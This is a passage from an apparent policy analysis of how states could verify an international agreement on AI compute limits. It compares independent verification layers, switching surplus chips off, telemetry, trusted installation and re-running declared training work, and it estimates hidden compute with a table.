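Harack and colleagues want states to combine tools because each has weaknesses that another can cover. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to verify the whole agreement if the others fail.

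The benefit of combining checks depends on whether they fail independently. If three checks each miss 40 percent of violations for unrelated reasons, all three miss only 6.4 percent. But telemetry, attestation and signed job certificates all rely on the same chip, and one flaw in its firmware could defeat them together, so they count as one layer however many readings they produce. A sensor on the power cable and a puzzle timed by the verifier's own clock don't rely on the chip to report accurately.

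Baker and colleagues give timed challenges only a small part in their design. They suggest that the devices on the network could fill most of a cluster's memory with chosen data and check that the cluster can return it. This resembles the memory-filling test, and they present it as an additional check within a method whose main analysis is still unsolved.

The layers that involve people need no new technology. Secretly using 4,000 chips declared idle would probably require engineers to set up the job and others to falsify the readings, and any of them could reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4. But a state could use a small, carefully watched team, and AI systems that write software may reduce the number of people it needs.

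More checks also mean more false alarms if any one of them can start an investigation. Requiring two checks to agree reduces false alarms but lets through violations that only one of them catches. None of the studies works out this trade-off for a real set of checks.

### Switching the chips off

If the operator has no use for the 4,000 chips, it can turn them off, which is the fallback Koopmanschap and Barten adopt. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible and think states could put it in place in less than a year. However, they have low confidence in most of their feasibility ratings, and the ratings assume political will comparable to the US response to the 9/11 attacks.

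Checking that chips are off is simple. Inspectors can unplug individual servers and watch them with cameras, or remove the chips from their racks and stack them on a table. For a whole building, they can measure the power supply if they also know about any backup generators. A chip that is off should draw no power, whereas a verifier watching an idle chip has to distinguish its normal power draw from that of a light job.

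The operator might want to keep some chips ready. The table shows how much hidden computing would still be possible in 90 days, again at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Arrangement for the 4,000 chips | Possible hidden operations |
|---|---|
| All on, with no check | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| All on, with hidden use limited to 5 percent | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| 3,500 off and 500 on, with no check | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3,500 off and 500 on, with hidden use on the 500 limited to 5 percent | 7.8 × 10²² |
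| All off | None |

Turning off most of the chips makes the remaining problem much easier and would cut false alarms from 480 to about 60 an hour. For chips that really are surplus, turning them off seems clearly better than testing them around the clock, and it saves electricity.

### When chips have to stay on

Powering chips off doesn't help with the 6,000 working chips, or with spares that must respond to customers within seconds. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable checks on a chip's activity would let permitted work continue, which should make states more willing to join an agreement. Telemetry and timed challenges are attractive because they work on existing chips and don't require the operator to reveal its code.

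Scher and Thiergart doubt that telemetry would be reliable without access to the code. They suggest that an operator could make training look like inference by running it about 20 percent slower, a slowdown that a state could easily accept. Gargiulo and Kulp later measured larger losses, of 28 to 69 percent, for the disguises they tried. A state that badly wants a secret model could still accept losses that large.

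Trusted installation, the research note's idea of having technicians from both states set up each chip together, may be simpler than either method. The technicians would know what software each chip started with, and cameras could show whether anyone touched the chip later. For spare chips, the technicians could also leave out the fast cables between groups of servers. Those chips could still run models for customers but would be of little use for a large training run. Trusted installation requires access to the building, which a rival state may refuse. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

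The other alternative is to rerun samples of the declared work. This gives much more specific evidence than a utilization figure or a solved puzzle, because it tests whether the declared code and data produce the declared result. Operators could still try to cheat, and Baker and colleagues describe training code that merely copies in weights calculated earlier and records that join pieces of different training runs. They propose countermeasures, such as requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data, but these have had only limited testing.

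Scher and Thiergart also estimate that the trusted data center for re-running work would take one to six years to create. Re-running can't check spare chips waiting for customers.
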